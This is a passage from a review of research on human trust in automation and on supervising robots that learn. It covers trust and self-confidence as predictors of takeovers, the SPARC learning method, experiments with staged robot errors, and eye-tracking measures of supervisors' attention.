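In the first replication, trust also had a correlation of −0.48 with the number of manual pump adjustments. This is weaker evidence that distrust leads to takeovers than it appears, because three of the nine operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode. Those six never changed mode, so their trust could not predict a switch, and at least part of the 0.31 must come from differences between people. The analysis also treats 324 runs by nine people as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the second replication, which had one run per plant instead of four,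 the correlation with manual adjustments was −0.08.

(A reader may come across FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, which lists one replication of the study and records it as failed. That failure concerns Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, from faith to dependability to predictability, and not the link between trust and use.)

The replications also show that trust ratings can miss faults that affect performance. In the first replication, trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly varying one. Pumping faults had no significant overall effect on trust, yet operators scored lower when the pump consistently delivered too much milk than when it varied at random (90.8 against 95.1). Similarly, a supervisor might lose trust in a robot arm because its status display flickers, but keep trusting one that always presses slightly too hard.

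Participants' stated intentions did not reliably predict their behavior either. In the second replication, 10 of the 11 participants said after their first run with the automatic pump that they would like to use it, but six of the 11 then ran the plant manually in the main session.

### Trust minus self-confidence

A supervisor deciding whether to take over has to judge the robot against the alternative, which is doing the job by hand. John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, studied this comparison with Moray on a similar simulated plant, and the two published the work in papers of 1992 and 1994. Their proposal is that people take over when confidence in their own manual control exceeds their trust in the machine. The quantity to watch is therefore

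trust − self-confidence.

Suppose two supervisors both rate their trust in a robot arm at 7 out of 10, but one rates their own skill with the controls at 9 and the other at 4. Trust minus self-rated skill is −2 for the first and +3 for the second, so only the first should be inclined to take over. Using the trust ratings alone, we would predict the same behavior from both.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) fitted a time-series model to operators' use of three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's own bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. Trust explains only part of this variance, since some of it is explained by the biases, which matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. Models of this type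 also usually use what the person did a moment earlier as a predictor, which can increase the variance explained because someone in manual mode will probably still be in it shortly afterwards.

Patton tested the idea with many more people. About 150 students matched package codes on one half of a screen while a truck slowly filled on the other. They had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An automatic alert could tell them when to do so, but it erred on two of every 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the alert, the students chose whether to use it for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

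Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than those who chose it once or both times, but those two groups gave similar trust ratings. Self-confidence fell steadily from students who never chose the alert, to those who chose it once, to those who chose it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust differed across all three groups.

Calling this prediction is problematic because students rated their trust after the block in which they had acted on their choice. Patton chose this order to avoid making them think about trust when choosing. But students who had just spent a block with the alert may have rated it differently because of that experience, or to justify having picked it. The automation also never dispatched a truck itself, so turning it off is only loosely comparable to taking control of a moving robot arm.

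In the same experiment, students who began by working manually later chose the alert more often than those who began with it. The ratings do not explain this difference, because self-confidence exceeded trust by almost the same amount in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 points). Patton suggests that starting without the alert may make its benefit more obvious.

Jieun Lee's second replication is consistent with the Lee and Moray account. Operators made an average of 45 manual adjustments when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, compared with 19 when trust exceeded self-confidence. The share of time they spent in automatic mode differed much less, at 25% and 31% respectively. All 90 of these cases came from the same ten people, so the result supports the account but is not a strong test of it.

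Some results don't fit this account. Drzakowski (2005) had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automatic screener they could choose to use. Trust affected whether they used and monitored it. Self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability, had no significant effect, alone or in combination with trust. Patton also cites Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), who found that people who trusted themselves more than the automation still didn't do everything by hand. The difference between trust and self-confidence is probably the best simple predictor, but people clearly weigh other things too.

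Self-confidence also may not match skill. In Patton's harder condition, the share of trucks dispatched on time fell from 63% to 57%, but students rated their own ability about the same. With a learning robot, a supervisor who has become comfortable with the controller may keep taking over from a policy that now does the job better than they do. More practice at taking over might make this worse, since Jieun Lee cites research in which people's self-confidence grew as they worked manually.

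### Robots that fail partway through a run

Desai and colleagues studied these questions with mobile robots in *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (2012). Participants guided a robot through a course and could switch between a fully autonomous mode and one that gave them more control. The robot did not learn. The researchers scripted its failures, scheduling periods of poor reliability at different points in the run.

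The drops in reliability affected trust and changed how often and when people switched modes, which fits the idea that failures lower trust and lower trust leads to takeovers. But participants' own actions explained their trust ratings better than the robot's performance did, so people may partly judge how much they trust a robot by remembering how much they let it do.

In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues asked participants to report changes in trust during the run as well as afterwards. When the robot's reliability dropped early, participants reported a loss of trust during the run that did not show up in the final questionnaire. A researcher with only that questionnaire would have seen people take control early and then report fairly normal trust, and might have concluded that trust had little to do with the takeovers.

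The 2013 experiment also included a robot that displayed how confident it was. This feedback changed people's choice of mode independently of their trust. Similarly, a warning light can prompt a supervisor to take the controls without lowering their trust in the robot.

### The average correlation

Patton's 25 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. An average of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. (The discussion in the same thesis gives the average as 0.13, and weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives about 0.16. None of these would make trust a useful predictor.)

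Most of the 25 correlations come from tasks in which a person agrees or disagrees with an automated alarm or recommendation. Only six concern whether people used automation or did the job by hand, which is the closest equivalent to a takeover. The simple average of those six is about 0.07, but it is very uncertain because the samples ranged from six to 23 people and some of the correlations probably share participants. Still, these six provide no better evidence of a link than the others, even though their tasks are the most similar to supervising a robot.

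The average has other weaknesses. Several studies contribute more than one correlation, and Patton notes that one paper reported its significant correlation but not the value of a non-significant one. Patton also had to exclude many papers that reported too few statistics.

The published review that followed, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. It found that in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

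This second result helps explain why researchers so often treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. Both rise when a machine improves, so an experiment comparing a good machine with a bad one will find more of both with the good one. But within either group, the people who trust the machine more may not be the ones who rely on it more. For a learning robot, the result suggests that a supervisor's trust ratings may rise well before their interventions decline.

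### Two supervisors and a misleading correlation

A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the relationship within each person. For example, two hypothetical supervisors might each complete two sessions and rate their trust from 0 to 10.

| Supervisor | Session | Trust | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Each supervisor intervenes less as trust rises. For both A and B, two more points of trust go with two fewer interventions. But a researcher who puts all four sessions into one calculation gets a positive correlation. The average trust is 5 and the average number of interventions is 4. Multiplying each session's two distances from those averages and adding the results gives

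(−3 × 0) + (−1 × −2) + (1 × 2) + (3 × 0) = 4.

The squared distances add up to 20 for trust and 8 for interventions, so the correlation is 4/√(20 × 8), or about +0.32. People appear to intervene more when they trust the robot more.

The positive sign comes entirely from B, who trusts the robot more than A does and also intervenes more. B might have been told to correct every small error, or might simply enjoy steering. Subtracting each person's own averages removes this difference. A's sessions then become (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), B's become exactly the same, and the correlation is −1. (With two sessions per person, a perfect correlation is guaranteed unless one of the ratings or counts stays the same, so a real study would need many more.)

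The right correlation depends on its purpose. An employer who wants to know whether trusting people intervene less as supervisors needs the correlation between people. A robot that has to predict whether its supervisor is about to take over needs the correlation within that person, which measures how their behaviour changes with their trust.

In Lee and Moray's research, trust may have influenced individual operators' use of automation even though the correlations across people were weak. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from their 1992 paper, all slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). Each is based on 18 people, too small a sample to distinguish such values from zero. Yet John Lee's time-series model, which followed operators' changing ratings and allowed for their individual leanings, described their use of automation well. A low average correlation between people is therefore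 poor evidence that trust has no influence on what a given supervisor does next.

### What the questionnaires measure

Some of the weakness comes from the ratings themselves. Muir's questionnaire, as Jieun Lee's version shows, has separate items for beliefs including competence (whether the pump "produce[s] the requested flow rates"), predictability (whether its behaviour "can be predicted from moment to moment") and faith (whether it will cope with future conditions). It ends with the question, "To what extent do you trust the pump?" The answers overlap heavily. In the first replication, ratings of competence and responsibility (whether the pump does the task it was designed for) had a correlation of 0.79, so it is hard to tell which belief an operator was acting on.

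The most cited trust scale, according to Patton, is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements concern reliability, and others concern whether the system is deceptive or has integrity. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that ideas such as integrity and benevolence carry over less well from people to machines than ability does. A supervisor who has no view on whether a robot is deceptive still has to rate that statement, and the rating counts toward the total score.

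Like Lee and See, Kohn and colleagues separate trust from beliefs about the machine and from reliance. They also separate it from a person's general tendency to trust and their sense of the risk. Questionnaires often mix these. A supervisor could rate a robot as highly reliable and still take over whenever it handles glass, because the rating covers only the robot, while the decision also depends on the consequences of a breakage. Researchers also write their own unvalidated questions, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2024) complain that researchers disagree over terms and keep adding constructs.

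A rating at the end of a session can also hide an earlier loss of trust, as it did in Desai and colleagues' 2013 experiment. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by inferring trust from behaviour. Their robot arm helped people pour chemicals. It learned only each person's preferences for its speed, height and distance, and adjusted to them. A program used measures such as reaction time and head movement to predict, with 84% accuracy, which of two robot movements the person would choose as better for trust. Nobody took over from the robot, however, so the result shows that behaviour can predict a stated preference, but not that trust predicts intervention.

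### Takeovers with other causes

Even a perfect trust rating would not predict the takeovers that Xu's model attributes to an outside cause. A supervisor might take the controls because the instructions make them responsible for the equipment, or because they want to find out how the arm feels to steer. If such motives are common, they weaken any correlation between trust ratings and takeovers.

Behaviour can also affect trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on, because they want to trust them. If so, a supervisor who leaves the robot alone for any reason may end up trusting it more. Asking for a trust rating before each attempt as well as after it would help separate the effect of trust on behaviour from the effect of behaviour on trust.

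People under a high workload can keep relying on a system even when they trust it less. In *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues, 2019), people played a picture-matching memory game with a robot partner that gave wrong help either 3% or 50% of the time. The robot's skill was fixed. Participants whose pupil size indicated a higher mental load gave lower trust ratings. The game had no takeovers, but the paper cites an experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) in which people under high load went on relying on a system that they trusted less, presumably because they had no attention to spare for doing the work themselves.

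### Failures that nobody notices

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied what makes people miss a machine's failures. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while automation checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The researchers scripted these levels, and the automation did not learn.

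When people had other tasks to do, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. With no other task, people detected failures well in both conditions. Complacency in this experiment therefore required both constant reliability and competing tasks.

Overtrust may not be the only cause of the missed failures, because people also look away when they are busy. Patton describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which participants under higher workload spent less time looking at the automated task and also trusted it less, the reverse of the pattern that Muir and Moray found. A supervisor with a heavy workload might therefore distrust a robot and still fail to watch it.

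An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes pilots who deliberately mistrust their automation so that they will keep monitoring it, particularly in situations prone to errors, such as changes of automation mode. The evidence is pilots' comments, not an experiment, but it shows that a low trust rating can reflect a working habit as well as an opinion of the machine.

A robot early in training fails often and unpredictably, which probably keeps its supervisor alert, as alternating reliability did for participants in the 1993 experiment. The risk of inattention should be greater once the robot's performance has settled at a good but imperfect level and the supervisor has taken on a second task.

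## Experiments in which people oversee or teach a robot that learns

People who believe the robot they are watching is learning may see its errors as a normal part of practice, or they may blame their own teaching. The operators of the simulated pasteurization plant had no reason to do either, because nobody had taught the pumps or expected them to improve.

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2016), in *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, gave a robot the ability to learn and compared users' opinions of it with its performance. People tended to prefer the learning robot, and they rated its capabilities higher even if it had done the task worse. Senft and colleagues suggest that a robot's ability to learn could also reduce the load people feel when they take on a new task.

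People who rated a worse-performing robot as more capable may have overtrusted it, or they may have reasonably counted its ability to improve as a capability. Such a rating becomes a safety problem if it leads a supervisor to leave the robot alone because of what it might later learn to do. The finding is about opinions, so it can't show whether people would do that.

The learning in that experiment was real, but most researchers stage it instead.

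### A small mistake after a lot of progress

Aliasghari (2021), in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, asked whether people overlook a trainee robot's small mistakes once it has clearly improved. First, 173 people rated the severity of various errors in preparing food. Aliasghari used these ratings to design an experiment in which 139 other people took the role of teacher to trainee robots whose progress and mistakes were staged.

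Participants' opinions of the robots rose as the robots got better at the task, but mistakes still reduced trust despite this improvement. Large errors reduced it more than small ones, though even a small error could reduce it significantly. The effect also correlated with participants' personality traits, so two supervisors may react quite differently to the same error.

It would be easy to call this an overreaction. But a late error can be a sign that something has gone wrong with a robot that had been doing well. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest update has damaged the policy. A damaged policy fails half the time and a sound one 5% of the time. After one failure, the probability of damage becomes

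(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

Successes then lower the probability of damage to 0.37, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.08, so the robot needs four in a row before the supervisor is less worried than at the start. Early in training, when a sound policy might also fail half the time, the same failure would leave the probability at 10%. The calculation doesn't include the size of the error, so a small slip can be as good a sign of damage as a large one, even though it does less harm.

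A sharp loss of trust after a late error may therefore be well calibrated if the robot is really learning and can get worse. Aliasghari's participants may not have reasoned this way, though. They may just have disliked seeing the robot fail at something they thought it had learned.

In a separate online experiment with 167 people, Aliasghari varied a practising robot's gaze, arm speed and types of pause. These changes affected how confident, proficient and eager to learn the robot seemed. A supervisor could easily mistake a pause caused by a slow computer for uncertainty.

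### When the teacher's own robot fails

People who have taught a robot themselves can also attribute its failure to their own bad teaching. In *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios*, Botti (2024) studied how people react when a robot they taught fails. Botti, who also publishes as Hedlund-Botti, had first examined this with Johnson and Gombolay in an experiment published in 2021. Participants taught a robot three tasks by demonstration, but the robot did not learn from them, because the researchers had programmed it in advance to succeed or fail.

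When the robot failed, participants trusted both it and themselves less. They also rated the task as more difficult, even though the failure came after their demonstration and couldn't have made it harder. Ratings of difficulty seem to depend partly on the outcome, much as Hart and Staveland warned about workload ratings. A supervisor may report a hard session because they had a lot to do, or just because they saw the robot fail at the end.

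The loss of trust in oneself complicates the proposal by John Lee and Moray that people take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the machine. If a failure lowered a supervisor's trust in the robot from 7 to 5 and their self-confidence from 8 to 6, self-confidence would still exceed trust by 1, so the failure would not make a takeover more likely. The experiment can't test this prediction because it measured attitudes, not takeovers. Confidence as a teacher is also not quite the same as confidence at the controls, and someone could easily lose one and keep the other.

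### Teaching compared with supervising

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that actively teaching a robot can protect people's trust in it. They randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot interactively or to take a less interactive role, which they called "supervisor". The robot appeared to learn appropriate behaviour for a healthcare setting, going from many mistakes to almost none over 15 trials, but the researchers staged this improvement by controlling its behaviour.

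Participants reported their trust as training went on. The robot's early mistakes lowered the interactive teachers' trust less than the supervisors', and the teachers came to trust the robot more with additional tasks. They also gave themselves more of the credit for its improvement than the supervisors did. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

This is compatible with the finding that a small error can badly damage trust, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Aliasghari compared people's reactions to larger and smaller errors, whereas Chi and Malle compared people in two roles. An error could lower everyone's trust, but lower it less among those who were teaching interactively.

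The timing of the errors probably matters too. Chi and Malle's robot made most of its mistakes early and then improved, which gave participants time to regain their trust. Aliasghari was interested in errors that came after the robot had made significant progress. If people need to see several successes before they stop worrying, they will give a much lower rating straight after an error than a few trials later.

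Responsibility may also explain some of the difference. A teacher who thinks they have corrected one fault has reason to expect that they can correct the next. In Hedlund-Botti's experiment, participants whose robots failed had no such success to take credit for, and their trust in themselves fell. Interactive teaching may therefore help trust recover when the robot improves, but do little for someone whose robot fails in the end. An experiment could test this by having a robot make the same late error in front of interactive teachers and supervisors, then following both groups for several more trials.

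The extra trust was not necessarily well calibrated. The teachers in Chi and Malle's experiment took credit for an improvement the researchers had arranged. Someone who overestimates their influence on a robot may keep it running, believing that one more correction will fix it. They may also trust it too readily with tasks it has never practised.

### How SPARC turns silence into training data

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) lets the supervisor change an action before the robot carries it out, whereas the supervisor in the Berkeley experiment reacted to movements the arm was already making. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*, compare SPARC to predictive text on a phone, which suggests a word, lets the user accept it or choose another, and adapts to the user's choices.

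The program stores a value for each action in each situation. At every step it selects the action with the highest value, and the robot looks at the object or place that it is about to use. Then it waits two seconds. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot carries out the proposed action and the program gives that action a reward of 0.25. If the supervisor orders a different action, the robot does that instead, and the ordered action gets a reward of 0.5. The program then updates the value of whichever action the robot carried out:

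new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in this situation − old value).

Here α sets how fast the values change and γ is a discount factor. The method is based on Q-learning, which normally uses the best value in the *next* situation, so credit for a later success spreads back to earlier steps. Senft and colleagues removed this feature so that anything the robot learned would come from the human. Their robot learns which action the supervisor approved of in a given situation, but does not work out for itself which actions lead to success.

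The supervisor never has to give an explicit reward, which saves effort, but the program can't distinguish approval from inattention. Suppose all the values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is zero. The robot proposes to pick up a spoon too early, and the supervisor, who is looking at their phone, doesn't intervene. The value of picking up the spoon rises to 0.125, so the robot will propose it again the next time it is in that situation. If the supervisor is watching then and orders the robot to pick up the bowl, the value of that action rises to 0.25 and it becomes the robot's first choice. The correction makes up for the lapse only because the situation came up again while the supervisor was paying attention.

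Under SPARC, a robot learns that an error is acceptable if the supervisor misses it. The supervisor's attention therefore matters more than in HG-DAgger, which doesn't train on the steps that the supervisor leaves alone.

### SPARC compared with giving feedback

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer simulation in which a virtual robot learns to bake a cake. The robot has to put a bowl on the table, add flour and eggs, mix them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The simulation has more than 10,000 possible states, and some actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt in failure.

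Forty people taught the robot using both SPARC and Interactive Reinforcement Learning, an earlier method developed by Thomaz and Breazeal. With the older method, the teacher mainly uses a slider to reward or punish the robot's last action. After a punishment, the robot tries to undo the action. The teacher can also click on an object to direct the robot's attention to it, but these clicks cover only some actions. For example, they can't send the robot from the shelf to the oven.

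Senft and colleagues found that SPARC made learning safer and faster without giving the teacher a high workload. They had predicted it would need fewer inputs and less mental effort than the older method. The prediction is plausible because a teacher using SPARC doesn't have to respond when the proposed action is right, and has less to correct as the robot improves.

SPARC lets teachers see each action in advance and also order any action they like, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference. Testing a version that previewed actions but offered only the older method's limited guidance would have helped to separate their effects. The teachers also had no other task. If they had, they might have missed the two-second window, much as busy participants missed automation failures in the 1993 complacency experiment. The robot would then have treated their silence as approval.

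SPARC also works better for robots that can pause before each action. A kitchen robot can pause before it picks up a bowl, but an arm pressing a memory card into a slot makes too many small movements to wait two seconds before each one. Researchers have since used SPARC with a robot in schools, where a person can also approve or replace the robot's actions one at a time.

The supervisor sees what a SPARC robot is about to do, but not why. Botti developed LIFI (Learns Interpretable Features from Interventions) to address a similar problem after an intervention. When a user intervenes because the robot is making a mistake, the robot communicates, in terms a person can follow, a feature of the situation that represents its understanding of the failure, and then updates its policy. This could help a supervisor notice when the robot has learned the wrong thing from an intervention. With SPARC,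 the supervisor would find out only if the robot later proposed the wrong action.

### Robots that make errors get different feedback

Errors also change how people teach. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two, the arm added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled onions outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods to the salad. People were always told "Please help the robot perform better", but the videos were recorded in advance and shown in a varied order, so their feedback had no effect on the robot's skill.

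Participants marked which part of the video each piece of feedback applied to. The 32 people in one group had to either rate the robot's behaviour as good or bad, or give it an instruction, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". The 30 people in another group typed whatever they wanted.

| | Choice of rating or instruction (32 people) | Typed feedback (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the video marked | Shorter after errors (p < 0.001) | Shorter after errors, but weaker evidence (p = 0.043) |
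| Detail of feedback | More instructions after errors (p < 0.001) | More words after errors (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent teaching | Longer after errors (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.672) |

The time result for typed feedback is more than a failure to find an effect. Huang and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.203, so the data were about five times more likely if errors made no difference to teaching time than if they did. (The exact figure depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed was plausible.)

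Participants in the first group may have spent longer on errors because they responded to them with instructions, which offered seven options, while ratings offered two. Participants who typed had to compose a sentence either way. The evidence that errors make people spend longer on teaching is therefore limited to one kind of interface. The very small p-values also warrant some caution, because the researchers used a test designed for independent observations, but each participant contributed six.

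More severe errors did not always get more informative feedback. Participants rated the robot's performance worst when it added dishwasher pods (4.3 on a scale where 5 meant "very poor"), but they used simple good-or-bad ratings more often for this error than for the others. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". An instruction to move left would not have taught the robot that dishwasher pods are inedible. The available controls can limit what a supervisor can teach, even if the supervisor knows exactly what went wrong.

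Participants who could type anything often only pointed out the error, as in "The robot missed the bowl, spilling onions", without explaining how the robot should pour next time. Others encouraged the robot with comments such as "you'll get it next time". A program that treated friendly language as approval would learn from such encouragement that the failed attempt was correct.

Participants gave all this feedback after the attempt and could not stop the arm before the pods reached the salad, so the study measured teaching effort and not intervention. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Chi and Malle (2023), in which people gave instructions less often as the agents they were teaching made fewer inappropriate responses.

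### Who could stop the robot?

Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, planned an experiment that included a stop button. Participants would first watch a video of a robot learning to cut a banana and pour medicine onto a plate. The four versions showed it downloading the skill, or learning it by trial and error, from a person's positive and negative feedback, or from a person's demonstrations. Everyone would then see the same final performance, so only the apparent method of learning differed.

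The test that followed was riskier. A sharp metal knife replaced the plastic one, and drugs labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics replaced the vitamins. The robot would make nine attempts with an overall success rate of 80%, or about two failures per person. Participants were to press a red button if they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, or thought the robot was acting unsafely or would fail. The learning was staged, and the robot's skill did not change during the test.

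Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, reported that people saw the robot as less humanlike when a user had been more involved in its learning. Care partners (caregivers, defined in the plan as nurses in assisted living facilities) rated its success with the medicine lower than the general population did. People viewed the robot more favourably when it was physically present than when they took part remotely. The paper also reported that trust depended on how successful people thought the robot was, not on how it had learned.

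This result may differ from Chi and Malle's because Moorman and colleagues' participants only watched someone else teach. They had no reason to credit themselves with the robot's progress, and such credit may have protected trust in Chi and Malle's experiments. The plan for the remote study also had just 15 people per learning method, which would have given it an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between the methods (an effect size of 0.44), but it could easily have missed a small one.

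Yurkovich (2020), in *This Is My Robot*, had 40 people work with a ground vehicle at a military training site. The design partly resembled Chi and Malle's. One group "trained" the vehicle's behaviour in a computer game, while the other used the game to learn what the vehicle could do. Both groups then worked with a real vehicle while doing a secondary task. Participants could choose between autonomous operation and remote control, so the experiment recorded a form of reliance as well as answers to a trust questionnaire. Yurkovich had planned the vehicle's movements in advance, so this is another case of staged learning.

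Neither the trust measures nor performance on the secondary task differed significantly between the groups, but those who trained the vehicle spent significantly more time in the game. Yurkovich thinks the extra time, together with trends in the modes people chose, may mean that users prefer a vehicle they have trained themselves. However, the two groups played different versions of the game, and training a vehicle may take longer than finding out what it can do.

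The experiments differ in how much they can say about intervention:

| Study | Robot's learning | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Senft and colleagues (2016) | Real | Attitudes and task performance |
| Senft and colleagues (2017) | Real | Teaching inputs, robot's errors and workload |
| Aliasghari | Staged | Attitudes |
| Hedlund-Botti and colleagues | Staged | Attitudes and felt difficulty |
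| Chi and Malle | Staged | Attitudes, including credit for improvement |
| Huang and colleagues | None, skill fixed | Feedback after each attempt |
| Moorman and colleagues | Staged, then fixed skill | Attitudes and use of a stop button |
| Yurkovich | Staged | Attitudes, choice of control mode and secondary task |

The 2017 SPARC experiment was the only one in which the researchers recorded interventions that also changed what the robot learned. In Moorman and colleagues' experiment, participants could press a button to stop an attempt, but this didn't change what the robot learned. The instructions asked them to press it whenever they expected a failure, so letting the robot make a harmless mistake and learn from it would have meant disobeying. Supervisors of real learning robots often have to decide whether to allow such a mistake, and an experiment on that decision would have to let participants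 choose.

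## Eye-tracking studies of attention to the robot and to its interface

A SPARC robot treats two seconds without a correction as approval, whether the supervisor is watching its gripper or reading a message. An eye tracker can distinguish these cases. It may also help explain why trust ratings predict takeovers so poorly, because a supervisor who doesn't intervene may trust the robot or may not have seen what it was doing. But an eye tracker only records where the eyes point, and people can look straight at an error without noticing it.

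### What an eye tracker measures

Eye trackers use small cameras to measure where a person is looking, dozens or hundreds of times a second. Software then separates fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot, from saccades, the fast jumps between them. Researchers divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the gripper, the object and the status screen, and record which area each fixation falls in.

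Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, recruited 20 people to demonstrate pouring pasta and placing a ladle while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Every object had its own colour, so the software could identify what someone was looking at from the main colour around the gaze point. It counted a fixation if the eyes stayed on one object for more than 100 milliseconds. (Most fixations last between 100 and 500.)

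Dwell share doesn't measure how often the eyes move between areas, so researchers also count these transitions. Saran and colleagues found 12 times as many gaze shifts between objects when people guided the robot's arm by hand as when they did the pouring themselves in front of its camera, partly because they kept glancing at the gripper. But guiding the arm also took much longer (about 124 minutes of demonstrations in total, compared with 27), so the number of shifts per minute was probably closer to two or three times as high. The robot did not act on its own in either case and its skill did not change, so the results describe teaching by demonstration, not supervision.

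Another measure, stationary gaze entropy, describes how evenly someone spreads their fixations. If *p*ᵢ is the share of fixations on area *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Someone who looks at only one area has an entropy of zero, and someone who divides their fixations equally among four areas has an entropy of 2 bits. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. Researchers also measure pupil size, because pupils widen involuntarily during mental effort. They widen in dim light too, so experimenters have to control the lighting.

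None of these measures shows what a person understood. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) raise as an open question whether someone whose gaze matches the robot's goal has understood what the robot has learned. Gaze can also understate attention, since people notice some movements in their peripheral vision and can hear a part drop without looking at it.

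### What draws a supervisor's eyes

The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, predicts where people look while monitoring. It has four factors, which Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, apply to supervisors of robots. Salience is how much an area stands out. Effort is the cost of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is how much it matters to see it. In its simplest form the model adds them up:

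attraction of an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each term. A flashing status light has high salience even if it reports nothing important. A screen behind the supervisor takes more effort to check than one beside the robot.

Expectancy is the factor most likely to change as a robot learns. An arm that jams every few attempts gives its supervisor good reason to watch. When it jams only once an hour, expectancy falls and the supervisor will tend to look elsewhere, although a jam can do as much damage as before. If an update then makes the policy worse, expectancy should rise again, but only after the supervisor has seen some of the new errors.

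### Do people watch a machine less if they trust it?

People's gaze often reflects how much they trust a machine. Kohn and colleagues report that people monitor automation less when they trust it more, and cite work on automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues, who consider gaze a more direct measure of trust than many other behaviours. But a glance at the robot is evidence about trust only when the robot has a task to be trusted with at that moment. People may also check a machine because they have little else to do. Kohn and colleagues also report inconsistent results from attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of saccades.

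Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, tracked people's eyes as they played Overcooked AI, a game in which a person and a software agent prepare food in a shared kitchen. The agent was clumsy, rigid or adaptive. The researchers had designed the adaptive one using reinforcement learning, but the experiment compared finished agents, so people were not supervising one as it learned. People trusted the adaptive agent more, collided with it less and shared the work with it more evenly. Across all three agents, people who trusted their partner more looked at it less.

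Players also looked back at the agent more often in complex kitchens and less often when the agent was versatile. Ries and colleagues propose these revisits as a measure of how closely people monitor a teammate. The revisits would need to be compared within the same kitchen, though, because a crowded layout can produce many of them even if the player trusts the agent.

Whether trust affects looking or looking affects trust is also unclear. Trust may lead people to look away, but they then see fewer errors, which may keep their trust high. A heavy workload can reduce both, as in Karpinsky and colleagues' experiment.

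People can look at a robot less for reasons unrelated to trust. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021) followed people through three sessions with a social robot that nobody was teaching. During conversation in the first session, mutual gaze with the robot fell from about 73% of the time before a game to 58% after it. In the third session it hardly changed, at 69% before and 68% after. The early drop may reflect the robot's novelty wearing off. Researchers studying a learning robot could easily mistake the same decline for growing trust, since the robot would be improving at the same time.

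Goubard and Demiris (2025), in *Cognitive modelling of visual attention captures trust dynamics in human-robot collaboration*, modelled both "bottom-up" attention, which is drawn by something conspicuous, and "top-down" attention, which follows the person's goals. Separating the two seems more informative than measuring dwell share alone, since a supervisor might look at an arm because it suddenly moved or because they suspected that it was about to drop something. In nearly 25 hours of data from 29 people cooking with a robot, the balance between the two kinds of attention was a promising real-time predictor of trust. The study did not model any learning by the robot.

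### From trust to calibration

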